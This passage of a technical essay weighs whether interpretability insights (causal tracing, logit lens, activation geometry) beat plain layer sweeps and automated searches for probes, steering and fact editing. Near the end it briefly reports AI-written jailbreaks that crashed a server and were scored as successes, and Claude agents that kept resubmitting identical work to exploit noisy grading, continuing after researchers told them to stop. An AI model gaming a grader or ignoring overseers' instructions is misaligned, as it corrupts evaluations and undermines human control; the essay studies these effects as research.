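One survey respondent complained that the questions were absolute when they should have been relative, because research can have some positive effect without being the best use of limited time and resources. Answering a relative question would require knowing what the same time and resources would have achieved elsewhere, and neither the citation graph nor the survey contains that information.

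## What can a search find, and at what cost?

When a team can list its settings in advance, it can easily calculate its chance of finding a good one by random trials from the share of settings that are good and the number it can try.

### The odds of finding the fix

Suppose a team is training a probe on a model with 32 layers. The probe can read from any layer at any of five token positions, and the team can label its examples in three ways, each giving the probe a different target. That makes 32 × 5 × 3 = 480 settings. Another team has used a mechanistic insight to find a setting that clearly beats the usual one. We want to know whether searching the 480 settings would have found one as good.

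If 5% of the settings (24 of them) are as good as the fix, a random trial misses with probability 0.95. The chance that $n$ random trials include at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which reaches 95% at 59 trials. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, give the general version, $1 - (1 - v/V)^T$, where $v/V$ is the share of the search space that counts as a success and $T$ is the number of trials. Only the share matters, so a space of 48,000 settings of which 2,400 work also takes 59 trials.

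The formula allows the same setting to come up twice. A team that avoids repeats needs 55 trials instead of 59. Avoiding repeats matters much more if only one setting works. In that case $n$ different trials find it with probability $n/480$, so a 95% chance takes 456 trials, and the team might as well try all 480. If repeats are allowed, a 95% chance takes 1,437 trials.

A search can't find a fix that is outside its grid, however many trials it runs. For example, if the grid includes three ways of labelling the examples and the fix needs a fourth, even a million trials will miss it.

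Search spaces for steering vectors seem closer to the case where 5% of settings are good enough than to the case where only one is. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 behaviours, such as sounding apathetic or describing everything in terms of cooking. They gave each search 50 trials over all the layers and nine strengths, with an optimizer that used earlier results to choose each trial. On average, the search took 13.7 trials to come within 5% of the best score it would find. If the trials had been random, that would mean that roughly 7% of settings were good enough. But Robertson and colleagues compared each search only with its own best result, so all 50 trials could have missed a much better setting.

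A count of trials also leaves out large differences in how long the parts of a search take. If training a probe takes a minute and labelling the examples for one target takes two days, the 480 probes take eight hours and the three sets of labels take six days. Adding another target to the search takes two more days of someone's time, while adding another layer takes very little.

### The best score at each budget

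Most settings don't simply work or fail, so it is more useful to ask how good the best score is likely to be after $n$ trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, urged researchers to report this as a curve. If $V$ is the score of one random trial and $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr].$$

The best of $n$ trials scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all $n$ score below $v$ gives the probability that the best score is exactly $v$. A team that has already run 50 random trials can estimate these probabilities from its scores, so it can plot the curve without new experiments. Apart from the problem of lucky scores discussed below, the curve estimates $V_S$, the search half of but-for credit, with the budget measured in trials.

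Suppose a setting as good as the fix scores 82 and every other setting scores 70. The expected best scores for random trials without repeats are as follows.

| Trials | 24 settings work | One setting works | The fix is not in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 59 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 70 |
| 240 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 70 |
| 480 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 70 |

After ten trials, a team can hardly tell whether its grid contains one good setting or none. A short search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the insight was necessary.

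Dodge and colleagues found that the better of two methods often depends on the budget. When they classified film reviews by sentiment, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and a small neural network did better after that. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the budget rose from two hours to a day to ten days.

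The curve always flattens as $n$ approaches the number of trials the team ran, because the estimate can never exceed the best score observed. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about results beyond that number of trials. A flat curve after 50 trials therefore doesn't prove that more searching wouldn't have helped, since it would look much the same if a 51st trial would have found the fix.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is also too low on average. If two trials score 70 and 80, the best of the two is 80. But the formula treats the scores as a population to draw from with replacement, so it includes a 1/4 chance of drawing 70 twice and returns 77.5. The paper derives an alternative without this bias. Anyone who underestimates what the search would have scored will give the insight too much credit.

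### Options that don't matter, and advice about those that do

A full sweep of 480 probes is often feasible, but adding six ways of combining tokens and five learning rates would raise the number of settings to 14,400. A team that can't try them all has to choose a sample. Bergstra and Bengio showed that a coarser grid, though the obvious choice, is a poor one when only a few options affect the score.

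With a budget of 24 trials on the original grid, a coarse grid of four layers, two positions and three targets tests only four of the 32 layers, while 24 random trials test about 17 different layers. If position turns out to make no difference, half of the coarse grid's trials repeat the other half, whereas nearly every random trial still tests a new combination of layer and target.

Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks on eight image-recognition tasks. Only one to four of the networks' seven settings mattered on any given task. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied by task, so no single small grid would have suited them all. Random search with eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. When Bergstra and Bengio widened the search to include more ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random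 search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better networks than the narrower search had.

They also compared random search with experts who had earlier tuned a more complicated kind of network, with 32 options, by combining grids with their own judgement about what to try next. Random search matched the experts on four of seven tasks, beat them on one and lost on two.

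Learning that position is irrelevant would help someone designing a grid search, but it would hardly help someone searching at random, because random trials are already about as efficient as if they varied only the options that matter. To help a random search, an insight has to narrow down which values are good, for example by showing that the right layer is probably among the middle ten.

Measurements of activations can provide this kind of advice. Robertson and colleagues computed, for each layer, how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction just before the model starts to answer. They then confined the search to the 15 layers with the closest agreement. The average number of trials fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the final scores barely changed. Without the advice, then, the search would have reached nearly the same best score with five or six more trials. Following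 the advice also lowered the score noticeably in 8 of 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

When Hundia and colleagues repeated their layer-ranking experiment with free-form answers instead of multiple choice, the top three layers still recovered a median of 90 to 100% of the full sweep's improvement, depending on which tokens supplied the vector. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applies a similar shortcut to models that control robots, where each trial means running the robot through a task. Choosing settings mostly from the geometry of the activations gave 93% of the success rate of an exhaustive sweep while testing 3 to 8% of the grid. All three results support the claim that knowledge of representations reduces the searching needed, though in each case the full search could have found the good setting without that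 knowledge.

### When the winner is only lucky

So far we have assumed that each trial reveals a setting's true score. Real trials estimate that score from a limited number of examples, so keeping the setting with the highest estimate favours those that happened to get easy examples, a problem called selection error.

Suppose that all 480 settings have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, so there is nothing to find. The team scores each one on 200 validation examples. The standard error of each score is

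$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 480 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about three standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner would therefore appear to score about 88.5%, and the team would celebrate an 8.5-point improvement that doesn't exist.

In practice, the settings' scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the team scores every probe on the same 200 examples, so the probes share many of their mistakes. If the scores of every pair of settings have correlation $\rho$, part of the luck raises or lowers all the scores together and gives no setting an advantage. The expected exaggeration is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 8.5 points to about 4.3, which is still large enough to be mistaken for a real improvement.

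If the team tests only the winner, and only once, on a fresh test set, the score will not be exaggerated and will be 80% on average. But if the team sees a disappointing test score, goes back to searching and tests again, the test set starts to become more validation data and the exaggeration gradually returns.

A search can try the best setting and still discard it, even if the setting it chooses is then tested fairly. Suppose now that the fix has a true accuracy of 83% and the other 479 settings have 80%. On 200 validation examples, at least one of the 479 would usually score higher than the fix by chance. If the settings' scores were independent, the search would choose the fix only a few per cent of the time, and it would need more than 4,000 validation examples to choose it reliably. Someone who knew from the mechanism which setting to use would avoid this problem, since they would only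 have to compare that setting with the usual one. When labelled examples are scarce, this may be a bigger advantage than the computing time an insight saves.

Hundia and colleagues used only 50 validation questions per behaviour in their steering experiments, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the setting they chose from the top three layers scored 0.82 on the test questions, while the unsteered model scored 0.86. The gap is only two answers out of 50, so the setting may not be harmful, but any advantage it had on the validation questions did not carry over.

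Kramár and colleagues measured how much choosing by validation score helped their cyberattack probes. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical run, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the median reduction was 0.3, and for one design the error rose. The run that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen. Changing the design made a far bigger difference, about four points between the best design and a plain linear probe.

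Measuring the noise first can help guard against selection error. *Topological Steering* (2026) describes a search that begins by running the pipeline without steering under many random seeds. The spread of those results sets a minimum improvement, and later stages ignore anything smaller. With enough trials, though, some settings will exceed any fixed threshold by chance.

### Which options would anyone have tried?

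All of these calculations start from a list of settings. The 480-setting grid includes only the three targets that somebody thought of, and a competent team might never have thought of the one the fix needs.

US patent law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *In re Aller* (1955), the applicants ran a known chemical process at a lower temperature and with a stronger acid. The court refused the patent, holding that "it is not inventive to discover the optimum or workable ranges by routine experimentation" when earlier work discloses the general conditions. BlueIron's *What is routine optimization in patent law?* quotes this passage from the US examiners' manual.

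*In re Antonie* (1977) set a limit on this rule. The invention was a wastewater treatment device with a particular ratio of tank volume to treatment surface area. Nobody had recognised that this ratio affected the device's capacity, so nobody had a reason to optimize it, and the court sided with the inventor. Lawyers call a variable "result-effective" if earlier work recognised that it affects the result. Pool (2021), writing in a patent-office journal, explains that examiners who reject a claim as routine optimization must show that earlier work recognised the variable as result-effective. This requirement has loosened somewhat since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, which allows other reasons for thinking a skilled person would have experimented.

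A probe's layer is clearly a result-effective variable. Researchers have compared layers since at least 2016, so moving a probe from layer 14 to layer 12 would count as routine. Choosing a different layer for each input, as *Where to Steer* proposes, would be closer to *Antonie* if nobody had suspected that the best layer varies between inputs.

Targets fall in between, because everyone knows that the target matters, but the possible targets include any property that someone can describe and label. VK Law's *The Obvious Choice* discusses a 2011 patent appeal in which the earlier work covered so many possible compositions that finding the right one took more than routine optimization. According to BlueIron's *Patent Law FAQ*, an applicant can also argue that a known range was too broad to give anyone a reason to optimize within it. By the same reasoning, a critic can't dismiss a new target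 as something a sweep would have found just because everyone already knew that the target could be varied.

The comparison with patent law fails in two ways. Patentability is a yes-or-no question, while but-for credit depends on the search budget. It also doesn't matter in patent law how the inventor arrived at the invention. Someone who varied everything blindly and found an unsuspected variable could patent the result as easily as someone who understood it. An ordinary search would probably have missed a fix that passes the *Antonie* test, but the fix may still have come from an unusual search and not from an insight.

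Surprise should also count for less here than it does in patent law, where an applicant can defend an optimum inside a known range by showing that it gives unexpectedly good results. A sweep tries every layer regardless of what anyone expected, so it finds a surprising optimum as easily as a predictable one. If layer 3 turned out to be far better than every other layer and no theory had predicted it, the surprise might persuade a patent examiner, but all the credit for the finding should go to the sweep.

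What counts as a routine search changes with the tools. In 2019, searching over probes meant trying the layers and learning rates on a list a person had written, whereas a program that writes its own candidates can try options nobody listed.

### Searching over designs

AlphaEvolve, the program that Kramár and colleagues used on their probes, searches over code. It starts from a working program that people supply and asks a language model to write variations. It runs and scores each variation, then shows the best ones to the language model as examples for the next round. The search space is every program the language model might write, which nobody could list in advance.

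The starting program was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and then takes a weighted average. In one large run, AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs. It could change how the probe transformed the activations, how it combined the tokens and the penalty applied during training. Kramár and colleagues took all their activations from one layer halfway through the model and kept the same target, so the run did not search over layers or targets.

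Early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the weighted average with a maximum, which its starting point lacked. János Kramár had already found by hand that taking a maximum helps with long prompts. AlphaEvolve also added learned weights for combining the probe's several maxima. The more elaborate final design passed the values at each token through learned gates that control how much each one counts, then took both the highest and the lowest results across the tokens. Its training penalised large weights and overlapping directions.

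The table compares the results on test data. The overall error is a weighted average of nine error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

| Probe | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed jailbreaks |
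|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (the starting point) | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 2.87% | 7.79% | 1.11% | 42.28% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 11.28% |
| Best new design by people | 2.50% | 1.73% | 1.85% | 3.58% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 3.33% |

AlphaEvolve removed a little over a quarter of the starting probe's error. The resulting probe nearly tied with the best human-designed one, and the difference is well within the noise. Most of the improvement came from long prompts, where the starting probe had missed almost nine in ten attacks. Performance got worse on jailbreaks, which were not included in the score that guided the search.

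The improvement looked larger during the run. AlphaEvolve was optimizing a score that weighted the errors differently, and on that score the search closed about half the gap between the starting probe and a perfect one. Kramár and colleagues believe the large early improvement was partly selection error, because some random starting points happened to score well. They reduced this error by training each candidate several times.

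They report neither the money nor the computing the run took, so nobody can yet plot its score against its budget. They kept it affordable by saving the activations to disk once, so that testing a new probe didn't require running Gemini again, and by training candidates only on short prompts. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The work also took much of their own time. They recommend starting with a small run, finding out why the results fall short on data the score doesn't cover, fixing the set-up and then running a larger search, often repeating the cycle several times.

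People supplied a great deal besides the starting program. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the examples. The researchers chose the layer, the target, the formula for the score and the instructions to the language model. One instruction asked for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of. The researchers also picked the two designs to keep and retrained them on the final mixture of data.

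Kramár and colleagues' most important contribution may have been choosing the problem for the search to solve. The score included missed attacks in long prompts, so it rewarded designs that fixed a weakness people had already identified. Some of those prompts came from data the researchers otherwise kept for testing, which could have inflated the results. They think the effect was small, because the same designs did well on 12 public datasets with another model. But those datasets contain no prompts close to a million tokens long, so they are weak evidence about the long-prompt scores.

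The run is good evidence that a search can replace a clever idea about a probe's form, but much weaker evidence that it can replace mechanistic insight. The idea that the search replaced came from thinking about averages and maxima. The search also kept fixed the layer and the target, the two choices that a finding about Gemini's internals would be most likely to inform.

Other automated searches in 2026 went further with less help. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher told Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark where the correct directions are known, and left it running overnight. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human suggestions, it reached 0.97 within another day, matching probes trained directly on the correct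 answers. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that Claude found by itself and the researcher had never heard of. Bussmann replied that his own Claude agents had found a different solution to the same task and reached 0.989.

Claude's search went well beyond a sweep, because no list of settings would have contained that algorithm. The improvement came from published mathematics about representing data with few components, and Claude didn't need to discover anything about how a particular language model works. Gains on an artificial benchmark may not carry over to sparse autoencoders trained on real models.

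Coding agents show a similar pattern in other sciences. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four of them eight H200 processors each, 12 hours and a brief instruction to improve a score. They beat the best published result on every benchmark in the suite, mostly through better engineering and with little scientific reasoning. When the score is clear and each trial takes little compute, agents like these raise the standard an insight has to beat, so a search limited to the layers and positions of a 2019 sweep is now too weak a baseline.

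A wider search also finds more ways to exploit a flawed score. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, some early versions produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the score counted the missing response as a success. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find useful directions in sparse autoencoders, scores a direction on both how closely it tracks a concept and how well it steers, so an agent can't do well on tracking alone.

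Agents can even produce selection error deliberately. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which Claude agents submitted research to a language model for grading. Once the agents realised that the grades varied at random, they kept resubmitting identical work, hoping for a better grade. They continued after the researchers told them to stop.

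## Did mechanistic insight find a layer that a sweep would have missed?

The layer is the easiest option to sweep, so an insight is unlikely to lead to a layer that a sweep would miss. None of the insights discussed below did. Some reduced the work of searching, and one led to a worse layer than the sweep found.

Researchers have tested this question longest in factual editing, where they change a model's weights so that it gives a different answer to a factual question. They must choose a layer to edit, just as they would for a probe or steering vector, and they have a clear score for comparing layers.

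### Causal tracing and ROME

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which of these parts a model uses to recall a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same sentence:

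1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

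If putting back a single activation makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation must carry information about the answer. The size of the effect is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6.

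They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

This finding led them to an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory, which receives a key $k$ representing the subject and returns a value $Wk$ representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one computes its key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces $W$ with

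$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the edit's effect on other subjects small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while the added term is close to zero for an unrelated key. The edit therefore works much like a steering vector that applies only when the input is about the Space Needle.

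Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. They combined three measures into one score out of 100: whether the edit worked, whether it carried over to paraphrases, and whether it left similar subjects alone. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.2 and the best alternative scored 66.9. But this comparison is between editing methods, so it doesn't measure how much of the advantage came from choosing a middle layer.

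A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering this question. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues presented this as confirmation that tracing had found the right place, but the experiment was also a sweep, and it found a good layer without using the tracing results. Tracing has a strong claim to being the source of the team's choice, because they reasoned from it to the middle layers. It wasn't necessary, though, because anyone who had ROME's formula could have found the layer by running the same sweep.

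### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Averages over 1,000 facts can agree even if tracing doesn't locate any particular fact. If tracing does locate each fact, editing a fact should work best at the layers where that fact's own tracing effect is large. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

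They selected 652 CounterFact facts that the model already knew and traced each one separately. Many of the facts seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. Some had their largest effects in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score,

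$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})},$$

which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer and 0 if the edit changed nothing. Finally, they fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in this score they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both.

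| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains another 0.1% of the variation. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

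ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably comes from the failure there. The 94.7% is therefore not evidence that finding the right layer is difficult, since a user only had to avoid one bad layer, which even a small sweep would have revealed. Because the scores at the other layers were so close to the maximum, there was little variation left for tracing to predict.

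Hase and colleagues also devised four editing problems in which success was less automatic, each more like causal tracing than ordinary editing is. The problems were to make the model give the answer it had given under noise, erase a fact, strengthen a fact, and produce the correct answer from a noisy input. Across these problems and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest for the noisy-input problem, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. The conclusion also held for a second model, a second dataset, a second way of locating facts, and scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

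Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where the fact isn't stored because information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already guessed something similar about the middle layers, but edits to GPT-J worked across a wider range of layers than they guessed. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average, and they don't dismiss it as a scientific method.

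### What if the edit score leaves something out?

A defender of localisation can reply that changing a model's answer is too easy a goal. Removing dangerous knowledge also means making sure it doesn't come back when the question is reworded or the model is retrained a little. An edit at the wrong layer might change the answer but leave the fact in the weights, and the rewrite score would not show that the fact was still there.

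Phillip Guo and colleagues made this case in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They distinguished methods such as causal tracing, which look for the components with the largest effect on the output, from work that identifies the components that perform a particular step, here looking up a fact. They reported that edits confined to the lookup components held up better when the question's format changed and when someone tried to retrain the model on the removed facts. If they are right, Hase and colleagues' result counts against using causal tracing to guide edits, but not against every finding about where a model stores facts.

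This reply changes the score, but a search could use the new score too. Someone could edit each block of layers in turn, try to retrain the removed facts, and keep the block where retraining works least well. Each trial would take much longer than a rewrite test, so identifying the right components from the mechanism would save more time. The claim that the insight was necessary would be supported only if editing those components made the facts harder to retrain than editing the best ones from such a sweep.

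Causal tracing is still used in ordinary editing. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B to see which internal components change along with a fact. They reproduced the tracing experiments on this model and chose to edit layers 3 to 10, where the results favoured MLPs over attention most clearly. But they also compared eight candidate blocks of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. A team could use that comparison to choose its layers without any tracing.

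### One good layer for almost every fact

If the best layer differed a lot from fact to fact, a sweep for one fixed layer would miss much of the available improvement, and a method that located each fact could in principle do better. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured this potential gain by editing every test query at every layer of three models, using a refined version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each query, picked with hindsight, to the single layer that did best on average, which they call a golden layer.

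For most combinations of model and dataset, using one fixed layer worked nearly as well as picking the best layer for each query in hindsight. On CounterFact, using the fixed layer rewrote 98.7% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 100% in Gemma-3-12B, while picking per query reached 100% in both. The main exceptions were on the WikiBio dataset, where the fixed layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for picking per query. These gaps overstate what any real method could gain, because picking layers in hindsight adds selection error.

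*Golden Layers* also directly compares causal tracing with a sweep. On WikiBio, editing the layer that tracing chose rewrote 68.9% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma-3-12B. Editing the best fixed layer raised those rates by about 14 and 17 points. A team that used tracing instead of a sweep would have built a worse editor, so the but-for credit for tracing is negative in these two cases.

The comparison slightly favors the sweep, because Datta and colleagues chose the golden layer on the same queries they used to score it. They also report that layers chosen on a separate dataset worked well on new queries. Which layer works well depends much more on the model than on the fact.

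They then propose a way to estimate the golden layer without the 48 trial edits per query that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 XL needs. It uses gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error on an answer would change with small adjustments to the weights. For each layer, the method combines the gradients for the old answer with those for the desired new one and averages over a set of sample queries. It then picks the layer where the combined signal is most favourable. Datta and colleagues report that it chooses better layers than causal tracing with less computing. For a given set of queries, it can at best match the exhaustive search, because the golden layer is by definition the best fixed layer that search can find.

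A gradient measures how sensitive the model is to a change, but it doesn't explain how the model stores or retrieves anything. It is closer to Hundia and colleagues' shortcut for steering, which was also a way to search the same layers with less compute.

### The logit lens as a guide to steering

For steering vectors, there is a case in which a researcher stated the mechanism, derived a rule for choosing the layer, and ran the full sweep for comparison. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, starts from the logit lens, the trick of sending a middle layer's activations straight to the model's final output step. He turns it into a score for each layer $\ell$:

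$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right].$$

Here, $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation for prompt $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $t_i$ is the correct next token. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. $A(\ell)$ is the share of prompts for which the lens already gives the right answer at layer $\ell$. Computing it requires no training.

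Billa's reason for expecting this score to predict steering is that the output step is roughly linear. If $C(h)$ stands for the token scores that the lens produces from an activation $h$, then adding a steering vector $d$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

Adding the vector $d$ raises the probability of "Paris" if its readout, $C(d)$, gives "Paris" a high score. If $C(d)$ gives high scores to unrelated words, adding the vector has an unpredictable effect. At a layer where the lens decodes most answers correctly, differences between activations correspond to differences between output words, so the readout of a difference-of-means vector from that layer should give the right word a high score. Earlier layers may contain the same information in a form that the output step cannot use directly.

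This is a proper mechanistic insight, and it agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding that directions in late layers drive the output. Billa tested it on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. He used five families of prompts with one-token answers, including sums, capital cities and sequences such as the days of the week. For each family, he picked a target answer, computed a steering vector at every layer, and measured how much each vector raised the target's probability on prompts with other answers.

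The table compares three ways of choosing the layer against the full sweep. Percentages are shares of the largest effect the sweep found. The tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

| Prompt family | Best layer in the sweep | Highest logit-lens score | Always layer 24 | Highest tuned-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | Layer 24: 100% | 100% | Layer 21: 8% |
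| Arithmetic | 23 | Layer 23: 100% | 92% | Layer 25: −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | Layer 24: 100% | 100% | Layer 21: 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | Layer 24: 99.7% | 99.7% | Layer 22: 88% |
| Geography | 22 | Layer 25: 0.1% | 79% | Layer 22: 100% |

Using the logit lens to choose a layer gave the best one, or one almost as good, in four of the five families. In geography it gave the final layer, where steering had almost no effect. Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, avoids that failure and requires no measurement. Averaged over the five families, steering at layer 24 recovered 94% of the best effect, compared with 80% for the logit lens.

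The lens does better if one excludes the final layer in advance, because its readings there are unreliable in several models, as Billa had noticed. Steering at the remaining layer with the highest score then achieves at least 99.6% of the best effect in all five families, so a sweep could add almost nothing. This amended rule beats the fixed rule by about six points on average. But a user has to know to exclude the final layer before steering, and without that exclusion the geography vector would have failed.

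### Is it the mechanism or just the depth?

The fixed rule's success raises a doubt about the explanation. Lens accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 for every family and then rose sharply, and steering also worked only in late layers. Any two quantities that increase with depth will correlate, so this correlation doesn't show that lens accuracy explains where steering works.

Across 130 combinations of family and layer, Billa found a rank correlation of 0.78 between lens accuracy and steering effect. After he removed the linear effect of layer number, the correlation was 0.51, although for geography alone it was 0.37 and could have been due to chance. A straight line fits poorly when a quantity stays at zero for most of the network and then rises sharply, so part of the remaining correlation may still come from depth.

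The second check shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one. But shuffling also destroys any trend with depth, so we should expect this result even if depth explains the whole correlation.

The third check is more convincing. Billa looked only at layers where lens accuracy was above zero. Among these, higher accuracy still went with stronger steering, while layer number alone did not separate the layers where steering worked from those where it didn't. He gives no figure for how strong this relationship is. Most likely, alignment with the output matters, and the rule "steer late" captures most of its practical value for tasks of this kind.

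That advice may not apply to other targets. Billa scored the probability of a single next word, which a vector near the end of the network can raise directly. In a separate demonstration on a small Llama model, he removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and steering worked from the middle layers onwards.

### The sweep decided which lens to trust

The layers with the highest tuned-lens scores were poor places to steer in three families and slightly worse than the layer chosen using the logit lens in a fourth. Many researchers would have expected the tuned lens to do better, because it corrects for a slight mismatch between the format of middle-layer activations and the format the output step needs. The corrected readings are often much more accurate. At layer 22, for example, the correction raised accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70.

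Billa reasonably argues that the plain lens measures what matters for steering, because a steering vector passes through the model's real output step, which doesn't include the tuned lens's trained correction. This doesn't fit the geography result, where the tuned lens led to the best layer and the plain lens to the worst failure. In any case, the two mechanistic measures pointed to different layers, each for a plausible reason, and the exhaustive sweep settled which one to follow.

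Probe accuracy, an even more familiar measure, also did badly. Billa trained ordinary probes to recognise the target answer from the activations, and they exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. An activation in this model has 2,304 entries, enough for a probe to separate almost any two groups of prompts. A team that swept the layers but scored them by probe accuracy would therefore have chosen a poor layer. The mechanistic insight explains why probe accuracy is the wrong score, but a team that scored steering directly would have avoided the mistake without that explanation.

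Billa estimates that the lens takes about 30 times less compute than a sweep for a model with 32 layers. A sweep has to run the model once per layer for each prompt, while the lens needs one run plus a set of matrix multiplications that add about 10%. The absolute saving is small, however. Billa did all the work on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and the main experiments took about four hours, presumably including the sweep. Training a tuned lens took about eight hours per model, so this more elaborate measure probably took longer than the search it was meant to replace.

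The lens deserves much more credit if the team would not otherwise have run a sweep. Steering at the middle layer is a common habit, but on Gemma-2-2B it had practically no effect in any of the five families. Billa also steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 13 did not change the model's continuations, but at layer 22, which had the highest lens score, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The lens accounts for the whole improvement over steering at the middle layer, but it would save a team that runs sweeps only a few hours of computing on a gaming card.

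### Choosing what to steer

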